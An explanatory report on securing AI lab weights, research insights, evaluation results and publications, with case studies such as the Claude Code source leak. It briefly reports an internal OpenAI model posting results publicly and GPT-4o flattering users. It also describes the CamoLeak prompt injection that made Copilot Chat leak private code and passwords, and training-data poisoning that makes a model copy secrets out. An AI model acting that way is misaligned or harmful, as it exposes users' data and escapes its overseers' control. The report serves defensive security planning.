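Limits only delay a theft, so someone has to notice it in time. From WSL2 up, the developer records every sensitive action in a log that nobody can edit. At WSL4, the developer can send the log over a one-way hardware link to a separate network, where an intruder in the weight store can't erase it. Software then raises an alert about any communication that doesn't match a known, legitimate pattern.

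Some developers may also want a decoy, such as a fake set of weights on a poorly protected server. Employees have no reason to open it, so any access triggers an alarm. RAND includes decoys at WSL3 but reports that many experts think they don't work. Developers should not treat a decoy as a substitute for reading the logs.

Outside testers can find weaknesses that the system's builders missed. WSL2 requires a test by an accredited outside organisation. At WSL3 the testers also get the system's design, its code and an employee's login, so they can learn what an insider could steal. At WSL4, software inside the store repeatedly tries to send a message to the internet, and a separate team looks for more inventive ways to get data out.

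The outgoing limit is easy to test. For the invented model, a tester could send out a 100-megabyte dummy file, which should take about nine hours if the limit lets out 5% of the weights a year. If the file arrives in a few minutes, there is a faster way out that the developer doesn't know about.

### What developers say about their own security

Outsiders can check very little of what developers have said publicly about protecting weights. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports that, around the time of RAND's 2023 interim report, OpenAI said it gave outsiders access to its most capable models through an online service so that the weights "remain controlled". OpenAI has since said that it keeps its weights under strict controls. Neither statement identifies a security level or describes the controls in enough detail to test them.

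Journalists' accounts of Anthropic's website leak support the company's claim that its AI systems were not involved, but the journalists did not test how well Anthropic protects its model weights.

RAND's levels give developers a shared vocabulary, but RAND offers them as guidance and does not certify anyone, so a developer could claim to have reached WSL3 without having to prove it. The claim would be much more useful if the developer specified the level, which systems and copies of the weights it covered, which measures were still missing, and which outside tester had checked it. The tester could confirm the result without publishing details that would help an attacker.

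Estimates of the industry's progress are also vague. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels, but this guess does not show that any particular company has reached WSL2.

WSL5, the highest level, is still some years away. In 2024 RAND said that it was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. In a May article in *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said the task force wanted US developers to have the option of reaching it within three years. The target in the March 2026 draft is for a developer to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put the full set of protections into operation within six months of deciding to.

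Thiergart and colleagues thank contributors including OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head. According to the draft, contributors do not necessarily endorse it, so their involvement does not mean that either company has adopted it. It is unclear whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

A more limited facility may be possible sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a data centre that developers could build today to run finished models, using proven technology such as one-way data links. The design relies on fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It would not suit researchers who change a model every day, but it could protect a dangerous finished model years before the developer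 could protect its training network.

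## Protecting evaluation results and research documents

A developer can keep its model weights on a few guarded servers, but research knowledge spreads as people work. Researchers who invent a training method write it into code, discuss it in chat, present it on slides and remember it after they leave the company, so protecting it in one place doesn't protect it in the others.

This material is also tiny. At 25 kilobits a second, the strict output limit in the previous chapter's example, a thief would need 20 years to copy out a two-terabyte model but only about a second to copy out a one-page note of 3,000 characters. Sometimes the sensitive material is a single sentence, such as a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards.

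A thief may not need a computer to steal sensitive information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which friendly hackers tried to collect it just by looking around. The hackers succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half took less than 15 minutes.

### RAND's evidence on how insights leak

RAND's July 2026 report on algorithmic insights relies mainly on the judgement of 20 experts. Ten met in San Francisco for two days in May 2025, and ten took part separately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also held eight interviews and searched the literature for real cases. The experts judged which of the five attacker classes could use each attack method and how well defences would stop it. The researchers then adjusted the security levels where the defences looked too weak or too strong.

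The report lists 44 methods of attack. RAND's earlier work on weights supplied 38 of them, and six are new:

- A former employee passes on what they know.
- Someone draws secrets out of an employee in a friendly conversation.
- Someone reads a screen over an employee's shoulder.
- Someone watches or listens from outside the building.
- Someone hides a camera or microphone inside it.
- An attacker tampers with training data so that a model later copies secrets to a less secure place.

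The experts thought even the weakest attackers could exploit exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and former employees, trick staff, and plant malicious code in shared software. These attacks depend mostly on the defender's mistakes, as did the leaks from Anthropic's website store and Microsoft's storage account. A laboratory should therefore fix its settings and exit procedures before spending money on shielded rooms.

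This evidence has limits. Only one of the 20 participants had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety, while four were security engineers and four were security leaders. The group probably knew more about how thieves work than about how researchers share ideas. RAND converted the experts' yes-or-no ratings to a five-point scale, so a high score may show that many experts thought an attack possible, but not how easy it is. The report refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but the appendix does not contain them. Nobody has tested whether a company that meets a given level can keep out the matching attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn against using the levels as a compliance checklist.

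### What each security level adds

The insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, add measures to the weight security levels, and each one includes everything in the levels below it. Their main principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that each person or system can access only the parts required for their work.

| Level | Main measures added | What changes for researchers |
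|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Test models off the public internet, software that detects intruders, confidentiality agreements that cover insights | Very little |
| ISL2 | Sharing only with teams that need the material, access by role, encrypted and centrally managed devices, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers | They sometimes have to ask for a document |
| ISL3 | Formal sensitivity labels, documented compartments with codewords, file-system restrictions, monitoring for unusual behaviour | No personal devices or USB drives, and a logged process for sharing between compartments |
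| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, two-person access to the most sensitive insights, soundproof and shielded rooms | No cloud-based coding assistants, strict travel rules, remote work only from approved places |
| ISL5 | Isolated buildings, security-cleared staff, separate suppliers for key compartments | No remote work on insights, one top compartment per person, possibly living on site |

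Formal labels begin only at ISL3, and the file-system restrictions at that level depend on them, so an old design note without a label could be left unrestricted. Labelling only new documents therefore does little to protect old ones. Until reviewers reach the old files, a company can treat unlabelled files in research folders as restricted and set an end date for that restriction.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues trace one hypothetical request through every level. A researcher who chooses training data needs to know how a secret training recipe responds to different kinds of data. With no controls, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL1, she can open the recipe team's files herself, and so can anyone who steals an employee's login.

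At ISL2 the recipe team's leader sends her a summary that answers her question without revealing the recipe. At ISL3 she receives a similar summary through a logged channel, and the transfer raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged material. ISL4 requires a second approver and adds a hidden marker that identifies her copy. At ISL5 staff hand over the summary on a drive, under a two-person rule, because no network connects the compartments.

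From ISL2 up, the researcher gets roughly the same information at every level. Much of the protection in this example comes from a colleague writing a summary, which requires no new technology. The higher levels matter when the colleague is careless or dishonest, or when an attacker has taken over someone's account.

### One report with three sets of readers

Suppose a laboratory writes a report on whether its model can break into company networks. Some parts of an evaluation result are more sensitive than others, so the author splits the report into three files.

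| File | Contents | Label | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Overall score and conclusions | No restriction | All staff |
| Methods annex | Test tasks and scoring rules, which another developer could train on | Restricted | Evaluation team, safety researchers, one outside evaluator |
| Raw transcripts | Working attacks and the scripts that produced them | Highly restricted | Four named testers and one named safety reviewer |

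The laboratory can control access to these files by role, by project or by attribute. Access by role depends on a person's job. It suits the methods annex, because a new evaluator can read it on the first day without anyone changing the file's settings. It is too broad for the transcripts, because every evaluator could open the attacks from every project.

Access by project depends on a list of names. The four testers and the safety reviewer can open these transcripts but not those from other projects. People change projects and nobody removes them from the old list, so each project's owner should check its list every few months.

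Access by attribute checks several facts each time someone tries to open a file. The rule for the transcripts might require that the project is still open and that the reader is on the project list, in the office and using a company laptop. Access then ends automatically when the project closes. But the rule works only if its information is correct. If the staff database still lists a tester on a project she left in March, she can still open them.

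Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend controlling access by role at ISL2 and by both role and attribute at ISL3. They also recommend granting administrators extra privileges only for a specific task and a limited time. Administrators are easy to forget when listing who can read a file, because their access often comes from running the system rather than from the file's settings.

The author should create three new files instead of deleting passages from copies of the full report, because deleted text may remain in a document's version history or in email notifications. Someone can check the result by logging in as an ordinary employee and searching for a distinctive phrase from the transcripts.

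File permissions do not stop people from pasting a passage into chat. Testers can post a link to the file instead, so anyone who follows it still has to pass the access check. A private channel for each project also helps, if its membership matches the project list.

What staff remember is harder to control. Training can teach them to recognise attempts to get information out of them, but they also need to know which topics are off limits. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that departing employees may not realise that something they know is a protected insight. Before an employee leaves, their manager can review the protected insights they worked on and explain what they may still discuss. The laboratory should also end their access, collect its devices and ask them to confirm that they have deleted any copies from personal accounts.

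These steps work best against copying. According to The Indian Express, a federal jury in January 2026 convicted a former Google employee charged with stealing thousands of pages of confidential information on behalf of China. Copying that many pages can leave traces in access logs, but someone who remembers one training method and explains it to a new employer may leave no trace there.

### Internal AI assistants

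Many organisations have sensitive documents that every employee can open but hardly anyone can find. For example, a slide deck may sit in a badly named folder that someone shared with the whole company three years ago. Only the difficulty of finding it kept it private. An AI assistant removes that protection because an employee can ask a question in ordinary language and receive the relevant passage without knowing that the deck exists.

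A second problem arises when the assistant has wider access than the person using it. The assistant may search with its own account, which can read every folder, and answer anyone who asks. An employee who can't open the transcripts in the example could ask how the model broke into a mail server and get the working method.

The remedy for the second problem is to check the user's permissions when the assistant retrieves documents:

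1. The assistant passes the user's identity to the search system along with the question.
2. The search system discards every passage that the user can't currently open. It checks the live permissions, because those stored when it built its index may be out of date.
3. The language model receives only the remaining passages and writes the answer from them.

The check has to come before the model sees the text, because a filter on the finished answer could easily miss a secret that the model had paraphrased.

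This check does not protect the forgotten slide deck, because every employee has permission to open it. The laboratory therefore also has to remove organisation-wide access, as it would after an inventory. It can leave a folder out of the assistant's index until the folder's owner confirms who should read it.

The check also doesn't help if the developer has trained the assistant on the documents, because the information is then in the model's weights and there is no retrieval step at which to block it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that, at ISL2, someone review any use of sensitive insights as training data, and that the resulting model stay within the same security boundary.

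Attackers can also use an assistant to steal data that its user is allowed to read. In 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called CamoLeak on GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that hidden instructions could make the assistant leak code and passwords from a victim's private repositories. A permission check would probably not have stopped this, because the victim was allowed to read the files. The assistant also needs limits on where it can send information.

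The same applies to AI systems that can publish. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an internal model had posted results publicly.

### Broad access at OpenAI

A Reuters investigation that The Indian Express carried in November 2026 describes years of internal complaints about access at OpenAI. Five people familiar with the matter said some employees had raised security concerns before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. One concern was the wide access to code and research documents described earlier. Their complaints reached senior leaders and the board, and some of the employees came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with rivals than about security.

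Three people also told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and not every change went through a security test.

Broad internal access is a risk even when every employee is honest, because an outsider who takes over an employee's account can gain whatever access that employee has. Narrower access limits the damage. The security company Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 three of its researchers broke into ChatGPT accounts belonging to several OpenAI employees. From there they reached some internal systems, including the shared code repository. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to prevent similar attacks.

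OpenAI disputes that it neglects security. It says it has restricted access to sensitive work and now reviews its internal tools regularly, and one of Reuters' sources confirmed the tighter restrictions. Another source said a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers moved to security work in August. On 3 November, after Reuters had asked for comment, OpenAI announced a new round of security work. The post, reproduced by Mediafax, offers up to $172,000 for reports of exceptional flaws.

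Some accounts describe OpenAI as already very closed. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reported in July 2025 that staff could discuss certain projects only after formally receiving access, a system called "information tenting". Both accounts may be true, because a company can isolate its new projects while years of older documents and code remain widely available. Unmarked material often stays exposed this way.

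In late October, the security startup Cathedral Systems said it had broken into Slack channels where Anthropic's employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic account records. It is unclear from that statement whether Cathedral saw details of models.

#### The hidden recorder

In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Freedom Bunker's *OpenAI Says Employee Planted “Sophisticated” Recording Device In Office* (2026) quotes the criminal complaint, which alleges that he plugged the recorder into the back of a television around 28 September. Staff found it two days later. None of these accounts reports a conviction, and his lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

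A court filing also alleges that the engineer used an employee AI tool to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. It is unclear from the published accounts whether he already had permission to open those documents. If he did, a permission check would not have stopped the search. A log of his questions might have raised suspicion, but many employees have good reasons to ask about executives' travel.

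OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The statement does not cover conversations in the room, which a recorder would capture. The experts in RAND's study had disagreed about physical protections, and some cybersecurity specialists doubted that the most advanced ones were worth the cost. If the allegation is true, it supports searching meeting rooms regularly, but one small device on a television is little evidence that they need electromagnetic shielding.

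### Sharing with outside evaluators and governments

Outside evaluators often need information that a developer wants to protect, and they have secrets of their own. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call this a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something that the other has reason to keep private.

| Side | What it wants to protect | What it needs from the other |
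|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, model design, training methods and data, details of safeguards | Assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed limits and stores material securely |
| Evaluator | Test questions, scoring methods, sensitive knowledge contained in the tests | The exact model version, a version without safeguards, some details of design and training |

Evaluators commonly test a model remotely, on the developer's servers. This protects the weights but lets the developer see every question, which could then end up in training data and spoil the test. Some developers offer not to keep customers' data, but Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether evaluators get this option or could verify that their data isn't kept. Because of this risk, the creators of the ARC-AGI reasoning test used a "semi-private" set of questions for OpenAI's o3 model and held back their fully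 private set.

There is a reasonable argument for letting developers see the tests. After an early outside audit, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers know their models best, but would rather give evaluators more information about the model. Evaluators might spend time rediscovering known problems, but their findings would be more independent.

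One simple improvement is to give each model version an arbitrary identification number that reveals nothing about the model's design. The evaluator can then state which version it tested, and outsiders can compare that number with the number of the version on sale. This comparison depends on the developer reporting the number honestly, unless there is a technical way to check it.

#### Secure rooms and remote access

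Some tests require direct access to the weights, which creates a risk that they will be copied. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish discuss a language model from the French developer Mistral that leaked in January 2024, reportedly through an employee of a company that had received a copy. They propose that auditors work in secure rooms instead. Auditors would hand over their phones and could not bring paper or drives in or out, but would have full access to the model inside.

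A less restrictive option is a locked-down laptop that connects to the developer's system and offers only a screen and keyboard. It has no working USB port or printer connection, so copying a large file through it would be very slow. Volkov and colleagues think secure rooms could be good value in cities with many AI researchers, but they give no cost estimate and leave open whether working in one would reduce an auditor's productivity by 20% or by a factor of ten.

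Both methods protect weights better than documents, because an auditor can't memorise a trillion numbers but can easily remember how a training method works. The main way to protect a research document is to decide which parts the auditor needs, so the developer should first try to answer the auditor's question with a summary. If the auditor needs the full text, the developer can allow remote viewing without downloads and add a marker that identifies the reader. Neither measure prevents someone from photographing the screen.

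A room run by the developer also leaves the evaluator's tests exposed to the developer, which controls the computers inside. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary that can see the whole evaluation and tell each side only what it needs to know. Developers might resist giving up that much control. Hardware that isolates the test from both sides could eventually help, but an early demonstration handled only standard benchmark tests and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

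Government tests may contain classified information, and a government's copies of a developer's documents may become classified or controlled unclassified information (CUI). Before sharing anything, the developer and the agency should agree in writing on who can read the material, how long the agency will keep it and which results the developer will receive. Otherwise the engineers who need to fix a dangerous fault might not be allowed to read the report about it.

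### The cost to research speed and scrutiny

Compartmentalisation slows some work, but none of these sources measures by how much. City AM reported that information tenting had frustrated some teams at OpenAI and slowed collaboration. Experts in RAND's study disagreed about whether strict measures were worth their drawbacks, though neither side generally denied the threat or the drawbacks.

A rough calculation shows how the cost could exceed the benefit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Take the invented company from earlier that found a way to train with 40% less computing power. At that rate, the field as a whole would make an equal saving in about six months:

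8 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 5.9 months

If strict compartments slowed the company's own research by a quarter, it would lose six months of progress in two years, which is as much as the insight was worth. The comparison is crude, because the same compartments would protect many insights, some of which take rivals much longer to find. It also leaves out misuse. Protecting a method that would help a small group cause serious harm can justify longer delays than protecting a cheaper way to train models.

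Most laboratories could sensibly apply ISL2 to all research documents and ISL3 to a short list of named insights and dangerous transcripts. ISL4 and ISL5 make sense only for an organisation that expects a capable state to target it and is willing to change how its researchers work. Some of the measures at these two levels take years to prepare, so they do little to protect a single insight that will soon be obsolete.

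Compartments can also hide safety problems. Suppose a model passes a test because the answers were in its training data. A safety researcher can discover this only by comparing the test with the data, but the two may be in different compartments. At ISL5, nobody may work in two of the most sensitive compartments at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that this is particularly hard for AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

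A laboratory can give a few safety reviewers permanent read-only access to several compartments and log what they open. This access makes the reviewers attractive targets for bribery or hacking, so no single reviewer should have access to every compartment. The arrangement would still break the ISL5 rule for the top compartments, so a laboratory at ISL5 would have to choose between making an exception and accepting weaker scrutiny.

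Staff may also avoid looking for problems if they fear punishment for opening the wrong file. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 warned in an open letter that abrupt terminations were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized", according to Freedom Bunker. OpenAI said in a memo that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". Whichever account is right, staff will probably read fewer files if they can't tell which ones they are allowed to read.

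The access system should make that decision clear by refusing files that a person may not see. If the system lets a safety researcher open an unmarked file in the course of their work, the laboratory should not treat reading the file as misconduct. Copying the file or sharing it outside the team can remain a separate offence. The researcher should also be able to report that the file looks sensitive without getting into trouble for finding it.

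## Deciding on publication and responding to a leak

An organisation can reverse most decisions about internal access within minutes, but it can't take back a paper that people outside it have downloaded. Publication therefore needs its own review, even for files that staff can already share freely inside the organisation. The organisation also needs a plan for material that gets out without review.

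### When to review and who decides

The first review belongs at the start of a project. It can take just a few minutes, because the team only has to say whether the work might produce something dangerous and who would need to read it. The team can still change the design then, for example by testing an attack on a simplified system so that the published method won't work on real ones. A second review comes before anything leaves the organisation, including code, talks and blog posts.

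Many researchers consider misuse only when they fill in a form at the end of a project. The author checklist in *ReviewGuard* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted peer review, includes a question about safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. The authors answered that it did not apply, which seems reasonable for peer-review software. But such a form relies on authors to judge their own finished work.

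Researchers often recognise a danger without acting on it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks and found that 57% acknowledged possible misuse, but only 15% reported countermeasures. Code was missing from 43% of the papers, and their authors did not say whether security was the reason. A publication review should always produce a written reason for its decision, so that readers and later reviewers can tell whether material was withheld out of caution or habit.

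Four people are enough for most panels: an expert in the subject, a security specialist, someone who represents the outside users of the research, and a chair from another team. The author should present the work but not vote. A lawyer can join when a law or contract applies. If managers want to delay a paper for commercial reasons, they should record that as a separate decision, because otherwise a company can easily present commercial secrecy as a safety measure.

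Reports about Google DeepMind suggest that competitive motives can mix with other reasons for withholding research. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that the laboratory held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues before publishing. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, according to researchers, the company held back work that showed its own models performing worse, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* reports that Meta's research division FAIR also tightened its internal review in 2025, and that some employees said this limited their scientific freedom. These accounts rely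 on unnamed staff, who may have seen only part of each decision.

### Five possible decisions

| Decision | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | The work adds little to what is public, or helps defenders more than attackers | Nobody can reverse it |
| Delay | The danger ends with an event, such as a software fix | Someone else may publish first, and managers may keep extending the delay |
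| Publish findings without methods | Readers can act on the conclusion without the tool | Outsiders can't fully check the result, and a skilled reader may rebuild the method |
| Share on request | A few identifiable people need the full version | Any recipient can leak it |
| Withhold | The possible harm is extreme and no safe version exists | Outsiders can't find mistakes |

Anthropic chose delay for the unpatched flaws that Mythos Preview found.

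*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (October 2026) is an example of publishing findings without methods. It measures how people can influence the answers of AI search tools by posting material online. The paper includes the measurements but withholds the templates used to generate the posts. It argues that companies already sell this kind of manipulation, so a manipulator would learn little from the measurements, while people who run search tools need them to set priorities. A panel can easily check the first point by looking for such services. The second is a prediction about who will use the results, so the panel should ask someone who defends such a system for evidence.

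Most research doesn't need this discussion. An author can fill in a short form based on the sensitivity guide, and if every answer is harmless, a colleague from another team can approve release within two working days. Only items with a worrying answer go to the panel.

Suppose a laboratory sends out 300 items a year. Filling in a ten-minute form for each would take 50 hours in total. If 30 of the items also go to a four-person panel, and each member spends two hours per item, that adds 240 hours. Sending everything to the panel would take 2,400 hours, and many authors would probably look for ways to avoid it. If the panel misses its deadline, the case should go to a senior manager, so that the delay doesn't lead by default to releasing a dangerous method or withholding a harmless one.

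### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two research groups wrote papers about modifying the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted his to *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed the manuscripts that autumn, after the experiments were complete.

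In December the board recommended that the journals remove details that could help someone make the virus. Only selected scientists would receive the full papers, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. The advice was not binding, but both journals held the papers back, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports.

The plan depended on a mechanism for sharing the removed details, which nobody had built. The journals had agreed in principle to the redactions only if the US government developed such a mechanism, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. At the end of March 2012, the board was still calling for a secure way to give such information to people with a legitimate need, and said that many of the difficulties were legal.

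By then the board had changed its mind. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) describes how the researchers presented further data at a World Health Organization meeting in February and then revised their papers. On 30 March the board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's revised paper after some scientific clarifications.

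The two sides disagreed about facts as well as values. The majority thought the mutations in the papers did not produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The six dissenters thought the mutations in Fouchier's paper did, and that his paper would help someone misuse the research in the near term. The majority expected knowledge of the mutations to help health officials watch for dangerous strains in the wild. The dissenters replied that existing surveillance was too slow to catch such a strain before it spread, and that focusing on laboratory mutations might distract officials from more important natural ones.

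Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that Kawaoka credited the board's reversal to a better understanding of what the work meant for public health. The second meeting included health officials, influenza experts, journal editors and security specialists from several countries. If Kawaoka was right, the first review lacked information that its members could have asked for before anyone wrote a manuscript. That is a good reason to include a likely user of the research on a publication panel from the beginning.

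The reversal did not end the delay. The US National Institutes of Health endorsed publication on 20 April, but the Dutch government was using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised paper, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012). *Science* published it in June, as the blog emptywheel notes, about six months after the first recommendation. The board concluded that institutions should identify such problems early in the research.

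Redaction would also have hidden less than it seemed to, because both groups used well-known techniques. A skilled reader of the redacted papers would still have learned that the change was possible and could have guessed where to start. Health officials in countries where the virus was circulating might have lacked details they needed. Some board members also worried that other countries would think the United States was withholding useful health information and cooperate less. Before publishing a redacted paper, a laboratory should decide who will get the full version and test the channel for sending it.

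### What openness gives and what it costs

Staged release opens access gradually. In 2019 OpenAI used it for GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce misleading text. It published a small version in February, larger ones over the following months and the full model in November. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) still lists staged deployment as a safeguard, because it lets a developer watch for unexpected uses and change its plans. The developer can stop before any stage but cannot undo completed ones.

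Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights and people were downloading them from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Thousands of open-weight text models retrained to remove their safeguards are already available.

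Open weights also allow safety research that a closed service does not. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published its R1 model, and independent researchers used it to study the safety of a system nearly as capable as the leading ones. Few universities or small companies could have trained such a model. Publishing weights spreads control over the technology among more people, too.

Casper and colleagues argue that openness about methods and evaluations matters as well. One example is filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data. Some studies found that this greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, but another found it ineffective for gpt-oss. Researchers struggle to explain the difference because developers often don't say how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to filter it. These details would help others build safer models and would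 probably be of very little use to an attacker.

A general training method is a harder case. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," a DeepMind researcher said in the account that Slashdot quotes. Today's language models are based on the transformer, so almost the whole industry has built on work that one company published. In The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the head of the Norwegian-founded startup Iris.ai warned that the new rules would stifle innovation. Startups have an interest in free access to a large company's research, but what they gain from that access is also the benefit to weigh when deciding whether to publish. But someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast for safety work to keep up could reasonably see a slower spread of such methods as an advantage.

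The panel can often decide without settling that disagreement by comparing the harm of wrongly publishing with the harm of wrongly withholding, as with the threshold for internal restrictions. It can release a wrongly withheld evaluation method a month later, but it can't recall the weights of a model that helps people attack power stations once they are published. This favours publishing most papers and evaluation findings, and withholding working attack tools and the weights of the most dangerous models.

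### The first hours after a leak

Unmarked material causes a particular problem in a leak, because the people who respond may not know what they have lost. A file called "notes_final" might contain a lunch rota or a working attack. One person should lead the response and should call in a subject expert the same day, while the team works through these steps:

1. Close the source. Remove the exposed file and anything it links to, then check older versions, backups and copies that the organisation itself published elsewhere.
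2. Preserve the logs. Copy them somewhere safe before a cleanup script or an automatic deletion date removes them.
3. Establish what outsiders copied. List everything they could have reached, then mark what the logs show they took. If the logs are incomplete, assume that they took all of it.
4. Replace every password, key and token in the exposed files, even if nobody seems to have used them. Try each old one to confirm that it no longer works.
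5. Assess the harm as if the material were public. A reviewer applies the sensitivity guide on the assumption that the most capable attacker has a copy, and checks what it reveals in combination with other public records.
6. Notify the people affected. If a transcript describes an unpatched flaw, the maker of that software needs to know first. Counsel should check whether a law or contract sets a deadline for telling customers, partners or regulators.
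7. Decide whether to ask websites to remove copies.

The team should start each step without waiting for the previous one to finish, because replacing a key takes minutes, while working out who copied a file may take weeks.

#### When a takedown request helps

Most requests to remove leaked code or weights rely on copyright. In the United States, a copyright owner can use the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) to ask a website to take down an unauthorised copy. The owner makes the claim under penalty of perjury, and the user who posted the copy can dispute it. Under GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*, the site then restores the material unless the owner informs it of legal action within 10 to 14 days.

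A takedown request can draw attention to the material it targets. GitHub publishes the notices it receives and posts a link to the notice where the removed content used to be. It removes personal contact details, but redacts other information only if the sender asks. If only five people have seen a copy, thousands more could learn from a detailed notice what the file contains and who wants it taken down. The sender should describe the file as neutrally as the law allows and ask GitHub to redact any remaining sensitive details.

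Copyright claims are also unsuitable for some leaks. GitHub does not accept DMCA notices about "sensitive data" and has a separate process for reporting it, which is probably better for an exposed password. A copyright claim generally covers the text of a document or program, so it does not stop someone from explaining the idea in their own words.

Before sending a removal request, the organisation should count the copies of the leaked material and estimate how many people know about them. A request makes sense when the copies are few and the sites hosting them respond quickly. Once the leak is front-page news, a request adds little publicity but removes only a small share of the copies.

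### The Claude Code source, March 2026

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic released an update to Claude Code, its programming assistant, on npm, a site where developers share software. The package contained a source map, a file that links the compact code a computer runs to the code programmers write. Outsiders could use it to recover about 500,000 lines of original code in roughly 1,900 files. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reports that the company blamed human error and said the release exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. The model's weights did not leak either.

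According to the security company Trend Micro, the software that built the package creates source maps by default, and nobody had written the rule to exclude them. Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said staff had got one manual step wrong. The same product had exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025.

Tools that search for passwords or programming errors would not have helped. *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) notes that existing scanners did not cover this kind of failure and proposes a check just before publication. Even a basic version could have stopped the release by listing the files in the finished package and flagging a new 59.8-megabyte file. Cherny preferred more automation, with Claude checking the results, to extra procedures. That could work, but the final check should still be able to block a release without anyone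 having to remember to run it.

Anthropic withdrew the package, but accounts differ on where the code was. Trend Micro describes the full source as embedded in the map. Root.cz's *Anthropic omylem zveřejnil zdrojové kódy Claude Code, probíhá přepis do jiných jazyků* describes a link in the map to a downloadable archive in Anthropic's cloud storage. A response team facing a similar file should check for both embedded code and links, because withdrawing a package does not remove an archive stored elsewhere.

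#### How much harm it did

The code showed how Claude Code gives a model its instructions, tools and safeguards, which partly explain why the product works well. A rival could copy these ideas. But outside developers had already worked out parts of the program, and the main new information was Anthropic's plans, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). These appeared to include longer independent tasks, better memory and an unreleased assistant called Kairos that would run all the time. Cherny said Anthropic was still undecided about releasing Kairos.

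The leak also created a security risk. The company Tanium warned that attackers would study how the tool handles local files and enforces its safeguards. Anthropic can change both in later versions, so this knowledge should become less useful as customers update, but rivals will still know Anthropic's plans.

#### Copies, takedowns and a rewrite

A post on X that claimed to link to the code gained more than 30 million views, so Anthropic could not keep the leak quiet. By the time Root.cz reported on the leak, people had copied one repository of the code more than 41,500 times.

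After the Claude Code leak, GitHub applied one takedown notice to a network of about 8,100 repositories, according to Ars Technica. The notice named a repository and nearly 100 forks, or linked copies, and GitHub applied it to the whole network because it claimed that most of the forks infringed in the same way. Some headlines less precisely described 8,100 notices, including *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026).

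Many of the 8,100 repositories held only legitimate copies of material that Anthropic had chosen to share. GitHub removed them because the repository in the notice was linked to Anthropic's own public Claude Code repository. Anthropic then limited its request to one repository and 96 forks, according to Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Counters Massive Code Leak With 8,000 Copyright Takedowns*, and GitHub restored the others. Checking a random 50 of the repositories before sending the notice would probably have revealed the problem.

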